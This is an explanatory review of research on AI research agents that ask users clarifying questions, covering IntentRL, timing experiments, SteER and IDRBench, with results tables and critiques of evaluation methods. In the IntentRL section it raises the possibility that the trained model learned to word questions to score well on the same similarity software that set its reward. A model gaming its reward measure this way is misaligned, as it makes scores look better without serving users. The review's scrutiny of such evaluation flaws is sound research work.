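**Training on the model's own conversations.** After the first stage, the model opened conversations well but later repeated itself and wandered off topic, even when the user objected. So the researchers had it talk to a simulated user, added those conversations to the prepared ones, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture.

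In this stage, questions that repeat an earlier one, have nothing to do with the user's intents or merely restate the request lose points:

R = −2 × penalty + format

The penalty for a first repetition is 2, so the reward for a single repeated question is −2 × 2 + 1 = −3 points. The penalty for the next repetition is 4, so the reward falls to −7.

After the conversation, a larger model combines the original request and the answers into a detailed request, which an existing research agent carries out. Because the trained model only changes the request, it works with closed commercial agents.

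### What the trained questions achieved

Luo and colleagues measure the questions by intent precision and intent recall, but they define these terms inconsistently. When they describe the experiment, they call the share of hidden intents covered "precision" and the share of questions that match an intent "recall". In their later analysis, they use the standard definitions, which are the reverse.

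Precision is the share of questions that match a hidden intent, and recall is the share of hidden intents that the questions cover. The results fit only these, the normal definitions. Between three and nine turns, precision fell from 43.3% to 36.4% and recall rose from 14.2% to 27.5%. Asking more questions can lower precision but not recall, because an intent stays covered once a question has matched it.

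| Source of the questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| IntentRL | 36.4% | 27.5% |
| Learn-to-Ask | 21.1% | 18.5% |
| CollabLLM | 18.0% | 12.7% |
| OpenAI's question module | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen's question module | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Tell Me More | 5.2% | 5.6% |

Learn-to-Ask, CollabLLM and Tell Me More are earlier methods for getting language models to ask about missing information. The OpenAI row shows results for a recreation of ChatGPT's question step, not ChatGPT itself. The researchers built it with GPT-4.1 and a prompt from OpenAI's developer guide. A product that asks a few questions in one round also can't achieve high recall when there are many intents to find, but that wouldn't explain its low precision.

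IntentRL has another advantage in this comparison. The simulated user calls a question unimportant if its similarity to every hidden intent is below 0.8, and the software that measures this similarity also determined IntentRL's reward. The model may have learned to word its questions in ways that this software scores highly. When the researchers replaced the similarity reward with a language model's judgment, precision fell to 3.6%. They take this as evidence that similarity is a more stable reward, but some of the drop could be because training and testing no longer used the same measure.

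The quality of the reports matters more than either percentage. The next table gives the overall score on DeepResearch Bench and the personalization score on PDR-Bench, which pairs research tasks with profiles of real users.

| Research agent | Overall: no questions | Overall: own questions | Overall: IntentRL | Personalization: no questions | Personalization: own questions | Personalization: IntentRL |
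|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 | 5.73 | 4.59 | 6.17 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 5.29 | 5.99 | 6.10 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | – | 45.3 | 6.52 | – | 7.06 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | – | 42.1 | 6.62 | – | 7.21 |

IntentRL's questions improved the reports of all four agents. On DeepResearch Bench, the gains were mostly in coverage, depth and following instructions, while readability changed little.

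Qwen's own questions lowered its personalization score from 5.73 to 4.59. All four parts of that score fell, including fit to the user's goals and practical usefulness. A separate score for general quality also fell, from 6.71 to 5.29, so the questions may have made the reports worse overall rather than just tailoring them to the wrong preferences. Other methods' questions improved the same agent's reports on the same tasks, so the agent could benefit from a conversation.

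This result comes from 50 tasks on one benchmark, and Qwen's questions slightly improved its reports on the other benchmark. But it shows that asking questions can make reports worse, and Qwen's developer interface has the question step on by default. Fan and colleagues found that better questions from Qwen correlated with better reports, but this doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the correlation doesn't compare asking with not asking.

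### Why nine turns worked best

Luo and colleagues varied the number of conversation turns from 3 to 12. The report score and F1, which combines precision and recall, rose up to 9 turns. At 12 turns, recall was only slightly higher, and the report score and F1 had fallen. Longer conversations seem to add noise to the final request.

Nine questions are a lot for a user whose request was only eight words long. At a precision of 36.4%, between five and six of them would match nothing the user wanted. A simulated user doesn't lose patience, and the report score doesn't account for the time a user spends answering.

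The best number of questions probably also depends on how many intents the researchers hid. They instructed the model that expands each graph to choose at least eight intents worth asking about. For the Baidu requests, which lacked a few constraints, the average gain had almost leveled off by the third question. The manager's request mainly lacks two details, the kind of agent and the wish for a comparison, so one or two good questions could be enough.

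### Do the rubrics give away the test?

A serious objection to *IntentRL* is that its hidden intents come partly from the rubrics later used to grade the reports. Luo and colleagues tested the model on tasks it hadn't trained on, so it could not have memorized those tasks' rubrics. But when it asks a good question about a test task, the simulated user answers from intents based on that task's rubric. The answer then goes into the detailed request, so the research agent receives grading criteria that an agent that asked nothing would have to guess.

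Real users may not want what the rubric rewards. A rubric for the manager's request might reward a section on future trends, even if the manager has no use for one. The simulated user would ask for that section, and including it would raise the score.

To answer this objection, Luo and colleagues tested IntentRL on a different dataset, Rigorous Bench, whose expert-written tasks come mostly from other fields. IntentRL raised the quality score by 1.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the research agent, which suggests that the model can find gaps in unfamiliar topics. But the researchers used the same procedure to shorten requests and extract intents for these tasks, so the test doesn't fully answer the objection. CollabLLM did slightly better than IntentRL with two of the four agents.

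They also tried the unshortened requests. The overall score rose from 45.2 to 46.8 on DeepResearch Bench, and the quality score from 59.2 to 60.9 on Rigorous Bench. These gains show that the model can help even when nobody has removed details on purpose. The gains are weaker evidence about the rubrics, because when a request keeps all its original details, the intents left to discover are presumably those from the rubric.

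The PDR-Bench results are the best answer to this objection, because the preferences come from user profiles and the researchers didn't shorten the requests. IntentRL raised the personalization score by 0.44 to 0.81 points, but CollabLLM came close with every agent. With Qwen, for example, CollabLLM scored 6.11 and IntentRL scored 6.17. The transfer results are therefore stronger evidence for asking good questions than for learning to ask them from rubrics.

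### When the user cannot answer

Sometimes a user has no answer to give, because they have no preference or don't know the field well enough to have formed one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audits a simulated user's answers to two trained assistants. The simulated user stated no preference in 15% of its answers to one assistant and 17% to the other, and deflected in another 5% and 15%, respectively. It was instructed to deflect open-ended questions and to state no preference when its description gave none, so real users may do either more or less often.

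The audit also suggests that a question can draw out a detail without guessing it. More than 80% of the details the simulated user revealed came in reply to questions that named the right topic but not the detail. For instance, an agent could ask the manager how cost affects the choice without guessing a budget.

**Offering options** helps a user who would recognize the right answer but couldn't have produced it. *Mind2Report* (2026), a research agent for commercial reports, asks at most three questions and offers two or three options for each. *IntentRL* also offers two or three per question. In its training graph, the options come from the hidden intents, so every option is something a user wants. A live agent has to invent its options, and if it has misread the request, they may all be wrong. Adding "something else" lets the user reject them all.

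Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such questions on 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or having a smart lock installed. For each decision, half of them first answered two questions, each offering two options with a benefit and a drawback for each option. They then received an answer of about 200 words that followed their choices. Two of each participant's three answers broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing to deliver the lock in two weeks when the user needed it installed within one.

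The questions made participants more satisfied and more likely to feel that the assistant understood them. They also made participants less careful:

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were most likely to miss an error on a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with such an error and pointed out the error in 23%. When the error was on another topic, they accepted 43% and pointed it out in 37%.

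The higher acceptance is partly reasonable, because the answers given after questions suited participants' preferences better. Without questions, the assistant picked between the options at random. It also picked at random on the topic it hadn't asked about, so participants had more reason to request changes there too. Zheng and colleagues did not compare options with open questions, and the answers in their study were much shorter than a research report. Still, a manager who has just chosen "commercial products" from a list may be less likely to notice that the report covers the wrong products.

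**Showing an outline or a sample finding** gives the user something concrete to react to. A manager who sees the headings "Architectures", "Training" and "Benchmarks" can tell the report isn't what they need, even if they couldn't have described what they wanted. A sample finding, such as one product's price and usage limits, could prompt them to ask for its data-protection terms too.

The evidence for this is indirect. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people usually added missing details to their questions after reading an unsatisfactory answer. One user whom Pan and colleagues interviewed wanted to redirect the agent after discovering something important during the research. Neither study compared showing users a sample with asking them a question. *DRACULA* (2026) collects more direct evidence by asking users which intermediate actions they want a research agent to take, such as retrieving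 certain papers or planning a section.

An outline has the same weakness as Google's research plan, which most users reportedly approve without editing. A short outline with one real choice may get more attention than a complete plan. The prompt in *IDRBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive research agents, similarly limits questions to two at a time, each about a single high-level aspect of the research.

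**Restating the request so the user can correct it** requires the least knowledge from them. After the manager's answer, the agent could write: "I will compare commercial deep-research products on features and price, for someone choosing between them." The manager only has to spot a mistake. If they are planning a rival product instead of choosing one, they can say so before the research starts.

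*Clarify-Then-Search* and *IntentRL* both produce such a restatement but pass it straight to the research agent. Language models seem able to write one without adding much of their own. The rewriters Huang and colleagues tested left the detail open in more than 98% of cases where the answer was "unknown". It is less certain that users would notice a wrong restatement. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted many answers that broke the requirements, even though the requirements were on the screen beside the answer. A one-sentence restatement is easier to check than a 200-word one, and it is most likely to help if it names what the report will leave out, such as academic methods.

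## Deciding when in the run to ask

If the agent restates the request at the start, it can confirm only what the user already knows they want, and it knows very little about the topic itself. If it then asks the product manager which vendors to compare, the manager may have no answer, although the first search would have produced a list to choose from. If it waits until it has drafted a survey of academic methods, it may get a clear answer but have to discard most of the draft.

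*Beyond expert users* (2026) describes an example of asking too early. GPT-5.2 had to help a simulated shopper find a particular dress in a catalog. It asked 20 questions before it reviewed any dresses. Several of the questions were repeats, and the shopper could answer only some of them. When the model described real dresses in detail, the shopper discovered preferences they hadn't known about, and the model found the right dress on its last turn.

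### Supplying the same answer at five points

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of timing by not letting the agent decide when to ask. The study used 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW, each missing part of the goal, a constraint, an input or some context. Of these, 36 came from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 84, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

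Each model tried each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition it received the complete task, and in another it received the incomplete task and no help. In the other five, it started with the incomplete task and received the missing information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. These percentages refer to the number of actions the same model needed for the complete task, so if it needed 20, the 50% message arrived at the tenth action.

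The message looked like an afterthought from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent could not ask questions, so its skill at noticing gaps did not affect the results.

Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent commits itself to work that depends on the missing detail. They express this as an upper bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

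VoI(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, VoI(t) is its value at time t, and C(t) is the share of work already committed. An answer that would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points at the start can raise it by at most 20 once half the work is committed. The gain may be smaller, because the agent also has to reconcile the answer with what it has already done.

The paper defines C(t) as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail. Taken literally, this definition doesn't work for goals. Every action depends on the goal, so C(t) would reach 1 after the first action and the user's answer would already be worthless. The bound makes more sense if C(t) is a share of the work in the whole run. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions.

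Based on the bound, the researchers expected the value of clarification to fall at different rates for different kinds of information. The value of supplying a missing goal should fall quickly because the goal shapes almost every step. For a missing input, the decline should be gradual, since it affects only the steps that use the data and the agent may find the data by itself. Supplying a constraint late could even do harm. When agents learned halfway through a task that all figures in a budget report should be in thousands, they rescaled the finished figures and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

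### How quickly the answers lost value

The table shows the percentage of model–task pairs in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The columns from "At 10%" to "At 90%" show when in the run the agent received the missing information, and "Never" means it did not receive it.

| Missing information | Pairs | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
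| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 18 | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input | 28 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Constraint | 23 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Context | 5 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 65 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Input | 50 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 29 |
| Constraint | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
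| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 21 | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input | 24 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint | 31 | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| Context | 12 | 75 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 |

The effect is clearest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. Supplying the missing goal 10% of the way through the run raised success from 40% to 78%, almost the level of the complete task. Supplying it at 30% gave only about a quarter of that gain, and at 70% it gave none. These rates come from only 18 pairs, of which 14 succeeded at 10%, nine at 30% and seven at 70%.

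Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a missing input on MCP-Atlas helps until about the midpoint of the run. The direction is plausible, but the evidence is weak. When the input arrived at 30% or 50% of the run, the success rate was 36%, compared with 33% without it, and a single pair accounts for more than the whole difference. Most of the benefit came from supplying the input at 10%.

For constraints, each benchmark gives a different picture:

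- **MCP-Atlas:** agents did equally badly with and without the constraint, so there was no benefit for a delay to reduce.
- **TheAgentCompany:** no attempt succeeded under any condition.
- **SWE-Bench Pro:** success fell from 81% when the constraint arrived early, at 10% of the run, to 68% when it arrived at 90%, but was still above the 56% without it.

In Gulati and colleagues' table of results for SWE-Bench Pro, all four kinds of information still helped at 90% of the run, and a goal supplied that late raised success from 46% to 71%. These results contradict the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The claim does fit very late inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate fell from 33% to 25%, a difference of about two pairs.

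Coding agents can edit what they have written, which may explain why late answers still helped them. Part of the flatness also comes from the method, because an agent could finish some of the coding tasks in a single action, and for those tasks all five messages arrived at the same point.

The researchers also found that the models tended to succeed on the same tasks, and took this as a sign that the best timing depends more on the task than on the model. But the agreement may just mean that some tasks are harder for every model. It was strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made almost no difference.

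The researchers also estimated how much early work the missing information made useless, by calculating what share of the actions before the message were absent from runs with the complete task. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from 0% when the message came 10% of the way through the run to 22% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, where runs are shorter, it rose from 38% to 53%. These shares probably overstate the waste, because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may learn something about the database by looking through several.

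### When models choose to ask

In a separate experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could decide when to ask. Each ran 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany. The instructions warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to ask the user for it. A simulated user supplied it when asked.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Successful sessions |
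|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

When GPT-5.2 asked questions, it asked an average of 1.7, while Claude never asked more than one. Claude asked less but succeeded more often. The models also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show that Claude's questions were better.

Gulati and colleagues put the best time to ask about goals at 10% of the run, and judge that both models asked far too late. That figure comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, supplying the goal at 10% did not help. The two experiments also measure time differently, the first by the length of a run with the complete task and the second by the actual length of each session.

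All of these models date from late 2025, and newer ones may ask earlier. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 31 planning problems from paid consulting projects. The models could question a simulated client at any time. Each model asked between 87% and 98% of its questions before writing any code to solve the problem.

The few later questions were often productive. Depending on the model, 11% to 37% of questions asked before coding led to the confirmed resolution of a concrete problem. The share was about 56% for questions DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked when it had a first but incomplete solution, and about 71% for questions Hy4 Preview asked when it had a complete solution that had not yet passed its own checks. The comparison is biased toward late questions, because an agent with a failing solution has a concrete problem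 to resolve, while many early questions are only about the rules. Still, it suggests that asking everything at the start leaves some problems undiscovered.

How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with newer models, agents running in a program called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs. The rates varied less between models than between programs, so how often a model asks in one product may not predict how often it asks in another.

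### How far the results apply to research

The forced-timing experiment did not include research reports, and its percentages don't transfer directly to them. A typical MCP-Atlas task takes between 6 and 20 actions, so "10% of the run" means the first or second action. In a run with 100 searches and page visits, it would mean the tenth, by which time an agent could have learned the main ways to interpret the request. This fits the results of Tao and colleagues, whose agents did best when they searched before asking.

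Mistakes in research are also easier to undo than mistakes in office work, where an agent may send an email it can't take back. An agent that has read the wrong papers can ignore them, and loses mainly time and search budget. In *ResearStudio* (2025), a framework for research agents, users can reverse any action and edit any intermediate result.

*Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analyzing company data that repeats only the steps a correction affects. In one example, an analyst wants to know the main complaints about a product. After running the first few steps, the analyst sees that a filter uses only the ratings, not the text of the reviews. The analyst rewrites the filter, and the system continues from there with the data it has already retrieved. The paper presents this as a demonstration and does not measure how much work it saves.

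Much of the research may be useful whatever the user answers. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) compares how agents carry out the same task for users with different needs, and finds that reports can be strongly tailored to the user even when the underlying research is largely the same. In such cases, a late answer could still change the report. But those agents knew about the user from the start. The finding also would not help the product manager much, since academic papers rarely list the prices of commercial products.

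The largest difference is that research can change what the user wants. In the forced-timing experiment, the missing information was the same at 10% and at 90%, so a delay could only make it less useful. The product manager might learn halfway through that two vendors store customer data abroad, and only then realize that data protection matters most. A question about priorities would get a better answer then than at the start.

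These differences suggest asking about different things at different times. Before searching in depth, the agent should find out whether the manager wants a comparison of products, because almost every later step depends on the answer. It can wait to ask about the choice of vendors until it has a list to show. It should ask at the start about rules such as "use only sources from this year", since an agent that doesn't know the rule can finish the report without noticing a problem. Before writing, the agent could show its main findings and ask which matter most.

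### When an agent receives a correction but does not follow it

An agent may fail to change course even if none of its work is irreversible. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user changes the question during a search. In one example, a model is working out which team Louis Dunbar played for (the Harlem Globetrotters) when the user asks how many countries that team has played in. A model may look up the countries and still answer with the name of the team. *SteerSearch* calls this error answer-target anchoring.

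To measure it, they split multi-step questions into shorter ones that arrived while the model was working. They first tested small models trained with Search-R1, a method in which the question never changes. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of questions was 43% when it received the questions whole and 19% when it received them in parts.

Thakur and colleagues then trained the same models on searches interrupted at random points, and deleted any answer the model gave too early. Average accuracy on interrupted searches rose from 11.1% to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 36.6% to 44.6% for the newer Qwen3-4B. Adding a reward for reasoning that moved toward the new question raised these figures to 39.6% and 45.1%. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

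These models are far smaller than those in commercial products, and the answers were short facts, but the experiment still suggests a risk for longer reports. After the manager's correction, an agent might collect prices and then present them as a minor section of the academic survey. *PersonaCUABench* offers some evidence that larger models also fail to use what they learn from users. On information tasks, agents asked about a requirement the user had left out in 33 cases but met it in only ten. With the original request, they met the same requirements 61% of the time.

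### Letting the user interrupt

The eight people Pan and colleagues interviewed wanted to pause the research, change its priorities and add requirements while it ran. They disliked starting again after a run because it was hard to get back to the material from the point where they had wanted to step in. Pan and colleagues built InterDeepResearch to address these complaints.

The system shows the research as a running commentary, a diagram of which steps depend on which, and the full text of each source or note. A user who sees a problem can click "Stop" and type an instruction, and can also attach a passage from anything the agent has found. The agent then continues from the existing material. During a long run, the system replaces pages it has already used with pointers to their full text so that the model doesn't run out of space.

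In the researchers' example, a recruiter uses an agent to look for Chinese founders in a group of start-ups. The recruiter stops the agent because it is searching at random, and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later, the recruiter stops it again because it has invented some company names. Both corrections concern the agent's methods and accuracy rather than its understanding of what the recruiter wants, so letting users interrupt can prevent factual errors too.

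Fifteen frequent users of deep-research products tried the system on a task from a list and then on one of their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4.40 for flexible steering, 4.80 for showing what the agent was doing and 4.47 for satisfaction with the results. One said that changing direction was as easy as in a chat, whereas with Gemini they had to wait "dozens of minutes" before making a request. Others wanted to edit the agent's notes directly or delete material from its memory.

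The study found that people liked being able to steer, but it had no control group, so it does not show that steering produced better reports. Pan and colleagues also tested the system on two standard benchmarks, where it did about as well as leading research agents, but no user intervened in those runs. The design helps only users who are watching the run, as does ChatGPT's option to interrupt one.

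### Letting the agent decide when to pause

*An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes SteER, a system that chooses when to consult the user. *IDRBench* instead provides set opportunities to ask during planning, research and writing.

SteER divides a request into several directions, then divides each of those again, up to three levels deep. Before it follows a new set of directions, it estimates the benefit of letting the user choose among them. If it pauses, the user selects the directions to keep and can add others. SteER then updates its description of the user, which influences later searches and the final report.

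The expected gain is the work that the user's choice would save, minus the value of the directions the user would drop:

gain = Σ (cost of the work − usefulness)

The sum covers the directions that the system expects the user to drop. It pauses if the gain exceeds the cost of an interruption:

cost = C₀ × (1 + pauses so far / tolerance)

C₀ is the base penalty for interrupting this user. Each main direction has its own pause count and tolerance, so the penalty rises with repeated questions about the same part of the topic.

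Suppose SteER predicts that the user will drop two directions, each with a work cost of 0.8 and a usefulness of 0.3. The gain from asking is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.0. With C₀ = 0.7 and a tolerance of one pause, the first interruption has a cost of 0.7, which is less than the gain, so the system asks. A second interruption would have a cost of 0.7 × (1 + 1/1) = 1.4, so the system would not ask again for the same gain.

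This rule can fail in cases like the product manager's. If the system has misread the request and proposes only academic directions, it may rate them all as equally useful. It then predicts that the user would keep them all, calculates a gain of zero and doesn't pause. The formula leaves out the benefit of letting the user add a direction the system missed, which the manager would need to do.

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 research questions. For each question, a language model invented one or more users and listed five to eight aspects each would want the report to cover. SteER received only the first sentence of the user's description but could consult a simulated user during the run. Its reports scored 85.7 out of 100 for covering those aspects. The best competing system, GPT-Researcher, scored 79.5 with the full description and 74.6 with only the first sentence.

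The comparison favors SteER because the simulated user knew the list of aspects used for grading and chose directions to match it. The competing systems never saw that list, even when they had the full description. The same objection applies to IntentRL, whose simulated user answered partly from the grading rubric.

Changing C₀ gives a better indication of what the pauses contributed. SteER typically paused about ten times per run with C₀ at 0, and fewer than twice with C₀ at 0.8 or above. Coverage of the user's aspects generally fell as the pauses became rarer, with a local peak at 0.7, the setting that produced the 85.7. Each pause contributed more when there were fewer. A language model that decided when to pause without the formula far exceeded the intended limit of three pauses.

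Twelve graduate students, who could see the list of aspects, then compared SteER's reports with those of two other systems. In 58 comparisons, they preferred SteER's coverage of the user's needs 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the other system, and found its reports more focused about 83% of the time. Their judgments matter because the model judge's scores for individual aspects correlated only weakly with theirs (0.34). But the students were judging on behalf of invented users and saw only the finished reports. They did not answer any questions or wait for the research to resume, and Ai and colleagues did not measure how long either took.

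## Comparing runs with and without questions

SteER differed from its competitors in more than its pauses, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of consulting the user. A paired design removes the other differences. The same agent does the same task twice, once alone and once with a user to consult, and the researcher subtracts the first score from the second. Over n tasks, the average gain is

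gain = (1/n) × Σ [ S(with questions) − S(alone) ]

An easy topic raises the scores of runs both with and without questions, so its effect largely cancels out when the two are compared. Fan and colleagues' correlation between good questions and good reports doesn't cancel out this effect, so easy topics could account for some of it.

The gain reflects the combined effect of whether the agent asks, what it asks, what answer it gets and how it uses that answer. If the product manager's agent learns that the manager wants commercial products and still writes an academic survey, the gain is zero, just as if it had never asked. Thinking of a question might also improve a report even if nobody replied. A third run, in which the user answers every question with "no preference", would separate that effect from the value of the answers.

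### How IDRBench sets up the pairs

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, revised September 2026) applies this design to deep research. It uses the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, half in Chinese and half in English, each with an existing report. Some of the original requests run to about 800 tokens and leave little to ask about, so a language model shortened them by 10% to 90%. One original request, about the manga series *Saint Seiya*, was for each major character's power level, signature techniques, main story arcs and final fate. The shortened request was for an overview of the main classes of armor and their representative characters. The existing report stays the same and serves as the reference for what the user wants.

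Seven models from 2025 then did each task both with and without the option to question the user, using the same open-source research software. When a model had that option, it got at most one turn during planning, three during the research and one before writing. On each turn, it first decided whether a question was worth the interruption and, if so, wrote one or two. GPT-5.1 played the user, had the reference report and answered each question in under 50 words.

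Five scores, each out of 100, compare the new report with the reference:

- **Similarity** compares the meaning of the two whole reports, using the same kind of number lists as IntentRL's reward.
- **Three F1 scores** do this for sentences, paragraphs and passages of 300 tokens. Recall is the share of the reference's units that have a close match in the new report, and precision is the share of the new report's units that have one in the reference.
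- **Aspect coverage** starts from 8 to 20 aspects of the original, unshortened request. GPT-4.1 rates how well each report covers each aspect, from 0 to 5. A 3 against the reference's 4 counts as 0.75, and anything that equals or beats the reference counts as 1.

The overall score is the plain average of the five. Feng and colleagues also count turns, tokens and the price of each report. They did not run the agents on the unshortened requests, so the experiment cannot show how much asking questions made up for the loss from shortening the requests.

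### What the questions gained

The chance to ask raised the overall score by an average of 6.39 points. Every model gained on all five measures.

| Model | Alone | With questions | Gain | Tasks improved / declined | Turns used | Price per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | **75.6** | 79.0 | 3.4 | 63 / 24 | 1.3 | $0.47 → $0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | **80.5** | 5.0 | 77 / 18 | 1.9 | $0.99 → $2.22 |
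| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 6.4 | 72 / 21 | 3.4 | $0.39 → $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 5.3 | 74 / 23 | 2.7 | $0.15 → $0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 8.0 | 77 / 16 | 1.1 | $0.19 → $0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 5.7 | 65 / 31 | 3.1 | $0.14 → $0.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 11.0 | 93 / 6 | 4.6 | $0.02 → $0.03 |

GPT-5.1 scored highest without questions, but its lead of 0.08 points was effectively a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest with questions. The gains from asking questions differed more clearly. Grok gained 8.0 points from about one turn per task, while Qwen gained 5.7 from three times as many turns, even though it started lower and had more room to improve. An agent's rank when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will gain from asking the user questions.

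Weaker models generally gained more, partly because they started further from 100. Llama, Grok and Gemini each closed about 24% of their gap to 100, Claude 20% and GPT-5.1 14%.

Across all models and tasks, the score rose in 74.4% of cases, fell in 19.9% and stayed within half a point in the rest. Feng and colleagues conclude from the declines that being able to ask questions doesn't guarantee a better report. That is surely true, but chance may explain most of the declines. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain, 5.09 to 7.82 points, accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for variation between repeated runs.

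Their other results allow a rough estimate of that variation. Three setups, each with the same research model and the same simulated user, appear twice in their tests on a subset of 30 tasks. Each setup's two averages differ by 0.9 to 1.8 points. Differences that large in 30-task averages imply that two identical runs of a single task differ by about 7 points (one standard deviation). If questions had improved every report by exactly 6.39 points, chance differences of that size would still have lowered the score in about 16% of cases. This estimate rests on only three comparisons, and running each condition twice would give a much better one.

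### Which stage helped most

On the 30-task subset, Feng and colleagues also let two models ask at only one stage:

| When the model could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| Planning only | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| Research only | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Writing only | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| All three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Planning was the strongest single stage for both models, even though it allowed one turn and the research stage allowed three. The difference is large for Llama but half a point for Gemini, which is smaller than the change in averages between two runs of the same setup.

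Llama's gains from asking at each of the three stages separately add up to 14.7 points, but asking at all three gained only 9.7, so its later questions probably elicited much of the same information that one early question would have. Gemini's separate gains add up to 4.2 points and its combined gain was 4.7, which suggests that its later questions elicited something new. The advantage of asking during planning fits the forced-timing experiment, where supplying a missing goal helped most early in the run.

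### Closer to the reference, or better?

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the reference report is one of several reasonable answers. If the short request is the manager's and the reference compares commercial products, an agent that works alone and writes an excellent academic survey scores badly. It would have scored well if the benchmark had happened to pair the request with a survey. This is acceptable if the reference stands for one particular user's intent, but then the low score shows that the agent guessed differently, not necessarily that it did poor work.

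The scores also measure how closely a report resembles the reference, not how useful it is. A section that the reference lacks lowers precision, even if the manager would have valued it. A comparison with the wrong prices could score as well as one with the right ones, because none of the five measures checks facts. Feng and colleagues say that the scores do not cover accuracy or sources.

Aspect coverage is the closest measure of whether a report does what the original request wanted, and the best models had little room to improve on it. GPT-5.1 scored 95.6 without questions and 96.8 with them. Even without questions, it covered the requested aspects almost as well as the reference did, though it received only the short version of the request. Its largest gain, 5.8 points, was in matching 300-token passages, so much of its improvement came from writing a report more like the reference, which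 may or may not have served a user better. Llama's aspect coverage rose from 53.1 to 66.5, which is more likely to be a real improvement.

The simulated user is a more serious problem because it reads the reference report before answering. Its prompt tells it to answer "strategically", to guide the agent toward a report as similar to the reference as possible, and to redirect questions about minor points to the main focus. In the prompt's example, the agent asks whether to focus on upfront or total costs. The sample answer is that cost isn't the main concern, and that the user wants a practical comparison of ways to speed up computation on graphics processors.

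An agent can therefore ask a poor question and still receive a good answer. If it asked whether the report should cover single-agent or multi-agent architectures, the user in *IDRBench* would reply that they want commercial products compared, while the strict answerer in *Clarify-Then-Search* would say "unknown". *IDRBench* measures how much an agent gains from talking to someone who knows the target and wants to help the agent reach it, and is a weaker measure of how well the agent chooses its questions.

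### The checks on the simulated user

Feng and colleagues ran several checks on whether the answers revealed too much. In the English tasks, the longest run of words that an answer shared with the reference averaged 4.6 words, so there was little direct copying. ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, averaged 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is weak evidence because large differences in length lower the score. A 100-word answer copied word for word from a 5,000-word report would score only about 0.04.

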